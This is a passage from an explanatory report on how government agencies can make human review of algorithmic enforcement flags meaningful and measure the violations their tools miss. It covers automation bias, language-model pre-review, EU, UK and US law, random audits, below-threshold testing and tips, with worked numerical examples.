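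Requiring a written reason might help because it makes the reviewer answerable for the decision. Research summarised in *Computer Says No* (2021) found that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which weakens automation bias. But reminding reviewers that they are responsible may not be enough. In an experiment on choosing job applicants, people who had heard about the system's errors checked its advice more carefully, while a message about their own responsibility did not have the same effect.

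Requiring a written reason only for dismissals also encourages reviewers to confirm flags, because confirming is then less work. An agency worried about wrongful actions should require a written reason for confirming that names evidence other than the flag, such as "Employer confirms she left in March" rather than "score above threshold". A supervisor would have to read a sample of these reasons, since reviewers can paste the same sentence into every file.

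Reviewers could also judge the case before they see the score. Green considers this promising because experiments have found that people use an algorithm's advice better if they first commit to a preliminary answer. But most of these reviewers see only flagged files, so they would still know that the tool had flagged the case.

The agency could solve that by mixing in unflagged files without saying which they are. A few won't much change how likely a reviewer should think a violation is. If the regulator added 700 randomly chosen unflagged files to its 6,300 flagged ones, about four or five of them would be violators, and the overall share of violators would drop only from 22% to 20%. To halve it, the regulator would have to roughly double the reviewers' work. But 700 files are enough for a useful test. Nearly all of these firms are innocent, so if reviewers confirm 10% of them as violators,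 they are finding guilt in ordinary paperwork. The agency must not act against these firms, or the test could cause wrongful actions.

Planting cases with known answers is a more direct way to measure reviewers' errors. Airport security does this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see. An enforcement agency could use old flagged cases that a full investigation had settled, with the names and dates changed. It would also need to prepare replies to requests for evidence such as payslips, or the test would penalise the most careful reviewers.

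Suppose ten reviewers each see 20 planted false flags in a year and their true error rate is 20%. The team's measured rate will usually fall between about 14% and 26%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. One reviewer's measured rate could easily fall anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The agency can therefore use a year of planted cases to check whether its procedure works, but they are a poor basis for ranking staff. Planted cases also give reviewers feedback, which they rarely get. Participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody told them whether their decisions were correct.

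Tracking each reviewer's dismissal rate takes less work, because the agency already has the data. A very low rate is a clear warning when most flags are false. If the regulator's reviewers dismissed only 5% of their files, they would confirm 4,585 of the 4,900 false flags even if every dismissal were correct. But a normal rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is skilled. The skilled reviewer in the running example dismisses 64% of files, catches 1,260 violators and takes 980 wrongful actions. Someone who dismissed 64% at random would catch 498 violators and take 1,742 wrongful actions. Setting a target for dismissals would make the rate even less useful, because reviewers could meet it without reading the files.

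Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. These were only 13 volunteers, but an agency that wants its officials to dismiss false flags would be wise to tell them so and to count a correct dismissal as good work.

### Language models as first reviewers

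By 2025, an agency could also have a language model (software that reads and writes text) review flagged files before an official does. Michigan's food-benefit tool does similar advance reading, but it checks payments rather than flags. There is little public evidence on how accurately language models review enforcement cases, so the figures below are assumptions to show what an agency would need to measure.

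Suppose the regulator's language model forwards 95% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones to officials, and closes the rest. Officials now get 3,290 files instead of 6,300. The number of wrongful actions depends on whether the model and the officials make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Files for officials | Violators caught | Wrongful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 6,300 | 1,260 | 980 |
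| Model first, with independent errors | 3,290 | 1,197 | 392 |
| Model first, and it passes on every innocent firm that would fool the officials | 3,290 | 1,197 | 980 |
| Model first, and officials confirm everything it passes on | 3,290 | 1,330 | 1,960 |

In the second row, the model prevents 588 wrongful actions but causes officials to miss 63 violators. In the third, it saves the officials a lot of reading but doesn't prevent any wrongful actions. In the last, the officials trust the model so much that wrongful actions double compared with having no model.

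A persuasive AI-written explanation could well lead reviewers to approve a wrong flag. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, notes that people have trouble telling accurate AI outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as the systems become more advanced, and that the systems' writing is often persuasive. A risk score of 0.83 looks like a guess, but two well-written paragraphs about why a firm must have broken the law can look like the findings of an investigation.

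In-Mind also reports that adding a person tends to reduce accuracy where AI systems exceed human expertise. But overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. Before removing its officials, an agency would have to know how often the model flags innocent firms, and whether an official with better evidence could catch those cases.

The flagging tool and the language model can also share an error. If a Robodebt-style data match averages someone's annual income and puts the result in the file, a language model that reads the file may accept the average and explain clearly why the person owes money. Its approval would look like a second opinion, but both machines would have relied on the same false number. A second language model from another company might not help, because it would read the same file and may have been trained on much of the same text. It could therefore misread the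 same letter from a claimant who struggles with the language.

Checking a flag against different evidence protects people better than checking it with a different model. The agency could have the language model list the records that would clear the person, draft the request for those records, and set out the case for dismissing the flag. An official would make the decision after seeing the replies. The agency could use planted cases to test whether this helps. It would give half of its reviewers the model's notes and the other half the same files without them, then compare how many flags against innocent people each half wrongly confirmed.

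## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Few laws would require an agency to test its reviewers this way. The main question in European and British data protection law is whether a person took a real part in the decision. The strongest American rule requires an agency to check the facts before it acts. None of these rules limits the share of false flags that reviewers may confirm. Most of them also protect only individuals, so a company like the imaginary plating firm gains little from them.

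### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine or a stopped benefit would normally have such an effect. The right doesn't depend on how the software works, so it covers data matching and fixed rules as well as machine learning.

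There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most in enforcement, because the regulation's preamble names fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose for which legislatures may authorise such decisions. A member state could therefore let its tax office impose some penalties without human review beforehand. According to the preamble, people should still be able to obtain human intervention, but it isn't binding by itself, and the article spells out that right only for contracts and consent.

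Without such a law, the agency needs a person in the process, but it is hard to say how much that person must contribute. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

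The judges held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the recipient draws strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it had made no decision. If SCHUFA had been right, nobody could have given the loan applicant a full explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain and the lender didn't know how the score worked. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges warned that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" risked letting companies get round Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because the court found that a poor one led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

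An official's signature on each file may therefore not be enough. If a contractor scores taxpayers and the tax office penalises nearly everyone with a high score, the score could count as the decision. The law is less clear when one agency both scores and penalises taxpayers. That agency can explain its own score, so the gap in protection that worried the judges doesn't arise, but their point about the score's actual influence still applies.

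The share of scores that lead to action is a useful warning sign but a poor test of review. The skilled reviewer in the running example confirms 2,240 of 6,300 flags, or 36%, which is far from "almost all" and would pass. The coin-tosser confirms half and would also pass. If 95% of a different tool's flags were right, a reviewer who made no mistakes would confirm 95% of them and look like a rubber stamp. To judge the review, a court would have to find out what the reviewers did with the files.

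### The AI Act's rules for reviewers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more detailed. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI even after a warning. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

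Agencies don't have to comply yet. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but shortly beforehand the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

Even then, tax offices may not have to meet most of these requirements. The Act treats many law-enforcement systems as high-risk, but under a recital (a paragraph of the preamble), systems used by tax and customs authorities for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement. A tool that picks people for tax audits would be high-risk only if it fell into another high-risk category. The Dutch childcare model probably would have fallen into one, because the tax authorities used it to score applicants for a benefit. Someone wrongly suspected of underpaying tax could have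 less protection than someone wrongly suspected of claiming too much in benefits, even though both mistakes could cost them the same amount.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a scheme like Robodebt, no matter how many people the scheme wrongly accused.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The old rules therefore applied to HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout.

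The new definition is clearer than the old one, but it matters less. Erskine-Fox describes a change from a general ban on fully automated decisions, with exceptions, to general permission with safeguards. An agency can now usually make a significant decision by software alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards can all come after the decision, so an agency that suspended payments automatically and offered a human review the following week could comply, even though the family had already lost the money. The law remains stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

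This gives review two separate functions, which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), working with the law firm Shoosmiths, sets out in *Humans in the lead* (2026). Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. An agency may also owe a person a review under data protection law. LOTI advises that in either role, review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely, meaningful and competent.

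The legislation gives some guidance on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. Anyone judging a person's involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that governs law enforcement, applies the same test when an official reconsiders a decision. It also allows a minister to declare by regulation that a particular kind of involvement is, or is not, meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out quick approvals or to accept them.

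Regulators have tried to specify what reviewers should do. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarised early advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and its European counterparts. They advised reviewers to check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. The ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance between March and May. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

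Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in them. This evidence concerns hiring rather than enforcement, but benefit and tax agencies describe their software the same way. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected later that year.

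### Checking the facts first

The United States has had a more concrete rule since 1988, when Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. Its current text is in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The law applies when agencies compare computer records to check people's eligibility for federal benefits or to recover overpayments. An agency may not suspend, reduce or refuse a benefit because of a match until it has done the following:

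- independently verified the information
- told the person what it found and how to contest it
- waited for the person's time to respond to run out, which is 30 days unless the programme sets a different period.

The law also defines verification, and under that definition an official can't rely on the flag alone. The agency has to investigate and confirm the specific facts, including, where relevant, the amount of income, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. Robodebt's averaging would have failed this requirement because it didn't confirm when people had the income.

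These steps have two exceptions. An agency can skip verification if its Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, finds that the information covers only someone's identity and federal benefit payments and is very likely to be accurate. It can also act at once if waiting might threaten public health or safety.

The law's exclusions are more important. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. It doesn't apply to matches for tax administration, to most matches within a single agency's own records, or, since 2010, to the health department's searches for fraud, waste and abuse. An American version of HMRC's travel match might therefore be exempt if the payment were a tax credit administered by the IRS.

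Even where the law applies, agencies differ over what it covers, according to a GAO finding cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*. GAO partly blamed unclear guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, claims that federal protections are "almost never enforced" because enforcement depends on lawsuits by people who can least afford them. The article describes several bad cases but doesn't count how often agencies break the rule, so the claim may be exaggerated.

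The article also relies on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required notice and a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend that protection to disability benefits, allowing the government to stop them before holding a hearing.

### Federal rules for AI

OMB's current rules on federal agencies' own use of AI are set out in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). They set requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. AI used to detect benefit fraud or to decide penalties over benefits is presumed to be high-impact if the agency relies on its output to that extent.

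An agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who act on its output. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, "when appropriate", a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using systems that don't comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and small pilots are exempt.

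An agency can't avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. In this respect the memorandum is better designed than data protection law, where a meaningful review takes a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions. But the memorandum depends heavily on the words "principal basis". If a score only prompts a visit, and any penalty is based on what the inspector finds, the agency can argue that the score was not the principal basis for anything. That argument may be reasonable for a restaurant inspection, but it doesn't account for the burden of a long audit.

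Like the AI Act, the memorandum doesn't cover systems that only follow human-written rules. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person whose benefits an agency wrongly cut off can't sue under it.

When ACUS made its 2024 recommendation, an earlier OMB memorandum was in force, and Vought has since replaced that memorandum. The recommendation is advisory and applies specifically to enforcement, including against companies. Under it, staff should learn how to assess a tool's output before relying on it, and agencies should give people a way to complain about the results. It does not expressly call for a person to review every flag.

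### Telling real review from a formality

Together, these rules suggest four practical tests. First, the reviewer should look at evidence other than the flag, as the 1988 law requires. Second, the person concerned should be able to respond before the agency acts. Third, the reviewer should have the competence and authority to reject a flag. Fourth, the reviewer should sometimes reject one. HMRC was not subject to all of these tests, but its three versions of the Child Benefit checks show how they would work.

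| Test | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff check other evidence before payments stopped? | Yes, payroll records | No | Yes, payroll and other records |
| Could claimants answer before payments stopped? | No | No | Yes, within a month |
| Were staff able to judge the evidence? | Experienced compliance staff | Temporary staff, for whom HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated | Staff trained to search payroll records |
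| What share of flags did staff dismiss before payments stopped? | 13% | 0% | No figure yet |

The first rollout fails every test. The pilot passes most of them and still led to 1,411 wrongful suspensions, so passing the tests makes a review more likely to work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The American rule is also easier for an outsider to check, because the case files show whether an official obtained a payslip and when the payments stopped. Whether involvement was "meaningful" is much harder to establish, and an agency has a strong incentive to overstate it. So the American rule, though older and full of exceptions, is a better model for enforcement than the European and British definitions.

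### Does anyone have to look for missed violations?

These protections all belong to the person an agency acts against. The 600 violators whom the regulator's tool never flagged have no reason to challenge that outcome. A polluter's neighbours may have strong objections, but Article 22 gives them no right to a human review of the decision to leave the polluter alone, because that decision wasn't about them.

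American courts also leave agencies largely free to decide whom to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. This presumption makes sense because a judge who ordered one investigation would take inspectors away from another. But an agency that is free to choose its cases can still have a duty to find out how many violations it misses.

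A few of the rules come close to requiring a review of unflagged cases. Vought's account of AI risks includes systems that silently decline to act and people who deliberately trick a system into misclassifying them. Either could keep a violator off a tool's list. Vought also requires tests that reflect the results an agency expects in practice, but he doesn't require anyone to examine unflagged cases.

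The 1988 law has a similar gap. An agency's Data Integrity Board must usually see an analysis showing that a matching programme is likely to be worth its cost. The board can approve a programme that recovers more than it costs without knowing what share of overpayments the programme finds.

The clearest duty comes from laws about public spending. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, federal agencies must estimate improper payments in programmes where the risk of them is significant, normally from a statistical sample that includes payments nobody had flagged. The Act covers money the government pays out, so its estimates wouldn't show how many polluters an environmental regulator had missed. An improper payment may also be an official's mistake rather than a violation.

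In the UK, similar pressure comes from public audits. The state's chief auditor has qualified the DWP's accounts for 37 years in a row because of the level of fraud and error in benefits, according to a February 2026 statement by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, reproduced in Wired-GOV's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of benefit spending. The department described a reduction to 2.8% by 2028–29 as "impressive", but the committee wanted a more ambitious target. At the same level of spending, that reduction would cut overpayments by about £1.4 billion a year.

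Since December 2025 the department has also been able to look for overpayments by making banks provide information that helps verify whether claimants are eligible. This could reveal undeclared savings that the department's own records gave no reason to suspect. In some cases the department can also take money directly from a person's bank account without a court order. It has no duty to use these new powers and can decide how much to use them.

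A target for reducing overpayments encourages the department to find missed violations but doesn't count wrongful suspensions. The department could get closer to its 2.8% target by acting on weaker evidence, and the figure would not show how many honest claimants lost their payments. The department has already agreed to correct the records of 26,000 carers whom it wrongly listed as overpaid, after its flawed guidance led it to pursue some of them for debts. To find them all, it must review 200,000 cases over about two years.

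The committee asked the department to report each year how often it uses the new powers and with what effect. To cover both wrongful actions and missed violations, the report would have to state how many bank-data flags proved false, how many people lost money before staff discovered the mistake, and how much fraud and error the bank checks failed to find. A figure for money recovered alone would leave out the people the department had wrongly pursued.

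## How can an agency find the violations its tool missed?

An agency can't use the results of its checks to work out how much fraud they missed. The imaginary regulator knows what its reviewers decided in the 6,300 files they opened. It has no outcomes for the 93,700 firms that its tool didn't flag, so its records would look the same whether those firms included 600 violators or 6,000. The tool's precision would be 22% in both cases, but its sensitivity would be 70% in the first and 19% in the second.

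The selective-labels problem causes this, and it also produces false flags when inspection records are uneven. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may overstate an algorithm's performance.

A tool can pass the usual checks and still miss most of what it is meant to find. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the other jobs as remote, so a check of its precision would have raised no concern. Yet it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those jobs also paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught, because the model tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long advert, and long adverts are usually for better-paid jobs.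 An enforcement tool could likewise miss the most harmful violators, for instance if the largest polluters also employ the most careful bookkeepers.

### Why retraining doesn't close the gap

If the regulator fed reviewers' decisions back into the tool to improve it, it would add 6,300 files marked "violation" or "no violation". Some would be marked wrongly, and all would concern firms that the tool already flags. Suppose half of the 600 missed violators resemble the plating firm that pours its acid down the drain at night and files spotless returns. None of them would be in the new data, so the tool would have no example of a violator with spotless returns. If the regulator also counted every unflagged firm as compliant, the data would include those 300 violators as examples of compliant firms.

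*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies the same problem in insurance. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and use the results to update the prediction model. In simulations, this strategy could be "inconsistent": the model's estimates did not settle on the true values as results accumulated. The standard formula for updating the model remains correct as long as the choice of claims depends only on past data, but a long series of similar claims contains little information about other kinds of claims.

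Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk. A claim with a 20% predicted chance of fraud would be ten times as likely to be investigated as one with a 2% chance, but either could be chosen. This strategy learned the true values in the simulations. The general conditions for success are still a conjecture, and the simulations used a model with the right mathematical form, which a real insurer can't take for granted.

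Statisticians can sometimes correct for uneven records without new investigations. If inspectors visited one in 50 small firms, each result can stand for 50 firms. But these corrections only work if every kind of case had some chance of being examined, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. If inspectors never visit a certain kind of firm, there are no results to scale up. Their solution, which they tested on child-abuse hotline data, is to train the model on experts' decisions wherever the experts consistently agree. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief. If every inspector thinks firms with spotless returns aren't worth a visit, the model will learn to ignore those firms too.

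Existing records can still help an agency choose better audits. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues studied tax audits of Italian sole proprietors, where audit results exist only for the people audited. They developed a way to deal with this selective-labels problem without random audits, and found substantial room to raise more revenue. However, raising more revenue from audits is a different task from counting evaders who were never audited.

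### Random audits

A *random audit* is a full check of cases chosen by chance, whether or not the tool flagged them, so even the plating firm with spotless returns can be selected.

Suppose the regulator fully investigates a random sample of 1,000 of its 93,700 unflagged firms. About 0.64% of the unflagged firms are violators, so it should find about six. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 560 missed violators, close to the true 600. But chance has a large effect on such a small count, and the conventional 95% range runs from roughly 200 to 1,200. Even if the regulator knew exactly how many of its flags were correct, the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 53% to 87%. The sample is still useful because it rules out a total as high as 6,000 missed violators.

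A narrower range takes many more audits. The approximate number is

*n* ≈ 3.84 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *d*²)

where *p* is the share of unflagged firms in violation and *d* is the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of *p*. An estimate within half of the true figure (300 to 900 missed violators) takes about 2,400 audits. An estimate within a fifth (480 to 720) takes about 14,900, or nearer 13,000 after allowing for how much of the whole group that sample would cover.

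A very small sample can be falsely reassuring. If the regulator audited only 200 unflagged firms, it would have a 28% chance of finding no violators. Even if it found none, the tool could still have missed about 1,400 violators, as many as it flags.

The IRS has used random audits for years through its National Research Program. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between academics and IRS staff, reported that the programme audited about 15,000 returns a year, but that the number was falling and the agency was under pressure to cut it further. The IRS groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, draws a random sample from each group, and weights the results to represent the whole country. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit focuses on particular issues.

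The IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to find new kinds of non-compliance. It also trained an older risk-scoring system on these audits rather than its ordinary ones. This avoids the retraining problem, because the training data include returns that no tool would have selected.

In some years, Pakistan assigned all its income-tax audits at random. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* used those years to estimate how audits affected different taxpayers, including how much tax they later paid. In other years, when officials chose some or all of the cases, the programme lost an average of almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) per audit. The researchers estimate that their targeting method would have made money.

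Food benefits in the United States have a similar check. Chohlas-Wood describes how each state draws a random sample of recipient households every month. Auditors review each file again, interview the household and collect new information. They record the cause of each error, so the state can count how many came from caseworkers' typing and how many from unreported income. Because the sample includes only recipients, it can't identify households that the state wrongly turned away.

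Random audits produce a result that applies to all 93,700 firms, which the flagged files cannot provide. But they burden firms that did nothing wrong and are a very inefficient way to catch violators. About 994 of the regulator's 1,000 audits would be of compliant firms, while the same number of investigations on the flagged list would find about 222 violators instead of six. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation of tax audits, 53% of randomly chosen audits found less than $200 to correct. The regulator could reduce the annual burden by spreading the 1,000 audits over four years, if it were willing to assume that missed violations change slowly.

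A random audit also has to be thorough. If investigators overlook a quarter of the violations in the firms they visit, the estimate will be a quarter too low. The IRS adjusts its figures for misreporting that is hard for auditors to find, but the adjustment is uncertain.

### Checks just below the threshold

An agency can start by looking for missed violators among the firms its tool nearly flagged. Banks do this when they monitor accounts for money laundering. Their software often uses fixed rules, such as an alert when a customer's cash deposits pass a certain amount in a week. In below-the-line testing, analysts examine a sample of customers who fell just short of triggering an alert. If they find suspicious activity nearly as often among these customers as among those above the threshold, the threshold is probably too high.

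The regulator could do the same with the 7,160 firms that a lower threshold would add to its list, which include 300 of the missed violators. The table compares these firms with the other places the regulator could look.

| Where the regulator looks | Files | Violators among them | Files per violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged firms | 6,300 | 1,400 | 4.5 |
| Unflagged firms just below the threshold | 7,160 | 300 | 24 |
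| Flags that reviewers dismissed | 4,060 | 140 | 29 |
| All unflagged firms | 93,700 | 600 | 156 |
| Unflagged firms well below the threshold | 86,540 | 300 | 288 |

If the regulator investigated 500 firms just below the threshold, it would find about 21 violators. It could then estimate that lowering the threshold would add about 190 to 450 violators to the list, which is precise enough to help it decide whether to do so.

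But this check adds little to an estimate of all missed violations. Suppose the regulator split 1,000 investigations equally between firms just below the threshold and those well below it. The combined estimate would be no more precise than one from an ordinary random sample, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 86,540 low-scoring firms. The best split, about 220 investigations just below the threshold and 780 well below it, would narrow the margin of error by only about an eighth. Farahat had the same difficulty with job adverts, where one sampled advert in the largest group that the model had labelled as not remote could represent 300 adverts.

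A threshold test also covers only the activity that the tool scores. According to the US Justice Department, TD Bank deliberately excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearinghouse network, most cheques and many other kinds of transaction from its automated monitoring. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five employees. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

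Neither testing just below the threshold nor reviewing alerts more carefully could have revealed this gap, because unmonitored transfers receive no score and trigger no alerts. Finding it required comparing the volume that the software monitored with the bank's total volume, which can be done without opening any cases. The comparison also needs repeating as a business changes. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, the bank's monitoring stayed "effectively static" from 2014 through 2022 despite new products and risks. A regulator can likewise compare the firms its tool scores with its register of licences, although a business that never registered won't appear on either list.

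### Keeping some inspections for uncertain cases

An agency can also make random checks part of its everyday work by reserving some inspections for cases the tool wouldn't have chosen. Whether this has a downside depends on how fast violations change.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested the idea on customs records from three African countries that they call M, N and T. These countries had inspected nearly all their imports, so the researchers knew the outcome even for shipments that their simulated tool would have let through. They began with a month of data, retrained a machine-learning model every week, and gradually cut inspections from 100% of shipments to 10%. In one version, inspectors checked only the shipments with the highest fraud scores. In the other, one inspection in ten went to a shipment chosen at random.

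The table shows how much extra duty each version collected late in the simulation, as a share of what a perfect choice of shipments would have collected.

| Country | Share of shipments with fraud | Highest scores only | 10% of inspections random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The model in country T failed because trade had changed. Two countries had been the main suppliers of one class of goods until 2017, when a third quickly replaced them. A model that learned only from its own selections kept choosing uninformative shipments, even as it gathered more data. The random inspections covered only 1% of all shipments and brought in very little duty themselves, but the model learned from them and then made better choices with the other 90% of inspections.

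The researchers also tried more sophisticated ways to use the reserved inspections, such as choosing varied shipments that the model was unsure about. In country T the best of these reached 57.7%, only one point more than random choice. An agency could therefore start with random selection, which also gives an unbiased estimate of how much fraud there is. Random inspections are harder for smugglers to predict, too, but the simulation couldn't measure that benefit because it used past shipments whose importers weren't responding to the model.

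Henderson and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited taxpayers as the whole population. Each year a model chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000. The model had to find unpaid tax and estimate the average unpaid tax per return.

| How the returns were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
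|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, the rest by highest predicted amount | $41.3m | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Choosing only the top returns found the most money, although the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance. There was no sign of the collapse seen in country T. The researchers suggest that taxpayers changed enough from year to year, and the model made enough mistakes, that it explored by accident. But choosing only the top returns made the estimate of total evasion less accurate. Making 10% of the selections random cut that error by more than half.

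The third row shows the researchers' own method, which sorts returns into bands by predicted risk and draws at random within each band, taking more from the riskier bands. The agency may also choose a small group of returns outright. Every other return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can weight the results correctly by counting a return with a one-in-50 chance as 50 returns. This removes the bias, but individual estimates vary widely because a few heavily weighted returns can change the total. Their standard deviation was 31%, compared with about 15% for fully random audits. An agency would need to combine several years of estimates before relying on them.

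In the customs simulation, choosing some inspections at random could prevent a serious loss of revenue, while in the tax simulation it mainly improved measurement. An agency can't know in advance whether its own violators will change as quickly as country T's trade did. Reserving 10% of inspections for random selection is a reasonable precaution, because the agency loses little if they don't.

### Cases that officials choose

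Officials sometimes know things that a tool's data don't include. An inspector may have noticed that a restaurant is always full although its owner declares hardly any sales. Letting inspectors choose some cases uses this knowledge, but it also gives them a chance to favour friends or harass rivals. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, registered an experiment with Senegal's tax administration to compare selection by inspectors with selection by a tool.

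Inspectors chose half of one country's annual audit programme, and a risk-scoring algorithm that used a transparent formula, not machine learning, chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers calculate that even a machine-learning model would have raised the amount detected only moderately.

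The 47% estimate depends heavily on how Bachas and colleagues analysed the data, since another version of the paper from the same year put the shortfall at 89%. Part of the gap may also reflect effort, because inspectors may work less hard on audits they didn't choose. And inspectors may not have been better at recognising evaders. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, an early draft by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), found that the firms they picked were larger but had similar rates of evasion. An audit of a larger firm uncovers more money even if the firm is no more dishonest than a small one.

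Still, the experiment is a good reason not to let a tool select every case, especially where digital records are poor. It doesn't show that officials can find every violation a tool misses. Inspectors also follow habits, and if they rarely visit small firms, they will know no more about hidden violations there than the tool's data shows. An agency that recorded whether an official or the tool selected each case could compare the results of both with those of a random sample.

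### Tips and dismissed flags

Tips can reveal violations that leave no trace in official records. The plating firm's returns show no violations, but its night-shift workers know where the acid goes. An agency has to make sure it receives such tips and that someone reads them. TD Bank instead told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). Branch staff could have noticed things that the bank's software didn't monitor, so the bank weakened both its automated monitoring and the staff reports that could have filled some of the gaps.

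Tips can also help an agency estimate its tool's sensitivity. Suppose investigators confirm 100 violations that people reported, and find that the tool had flagged the firms responsible for 55 of them. Its sensitivity would appear to be about 55%, give or take ten points. This works only if people are equally likely to report violations that the tool catches and those it misses. They probably aren't, since workers and neighbours see dumping and smell fumes but rarely see false accounts. An estimate from tips could easily fall below the regulator's true figure of 70%. Tips can also reflect prejudice, which is why Chicago left complaint inspections out of its restaurant model.

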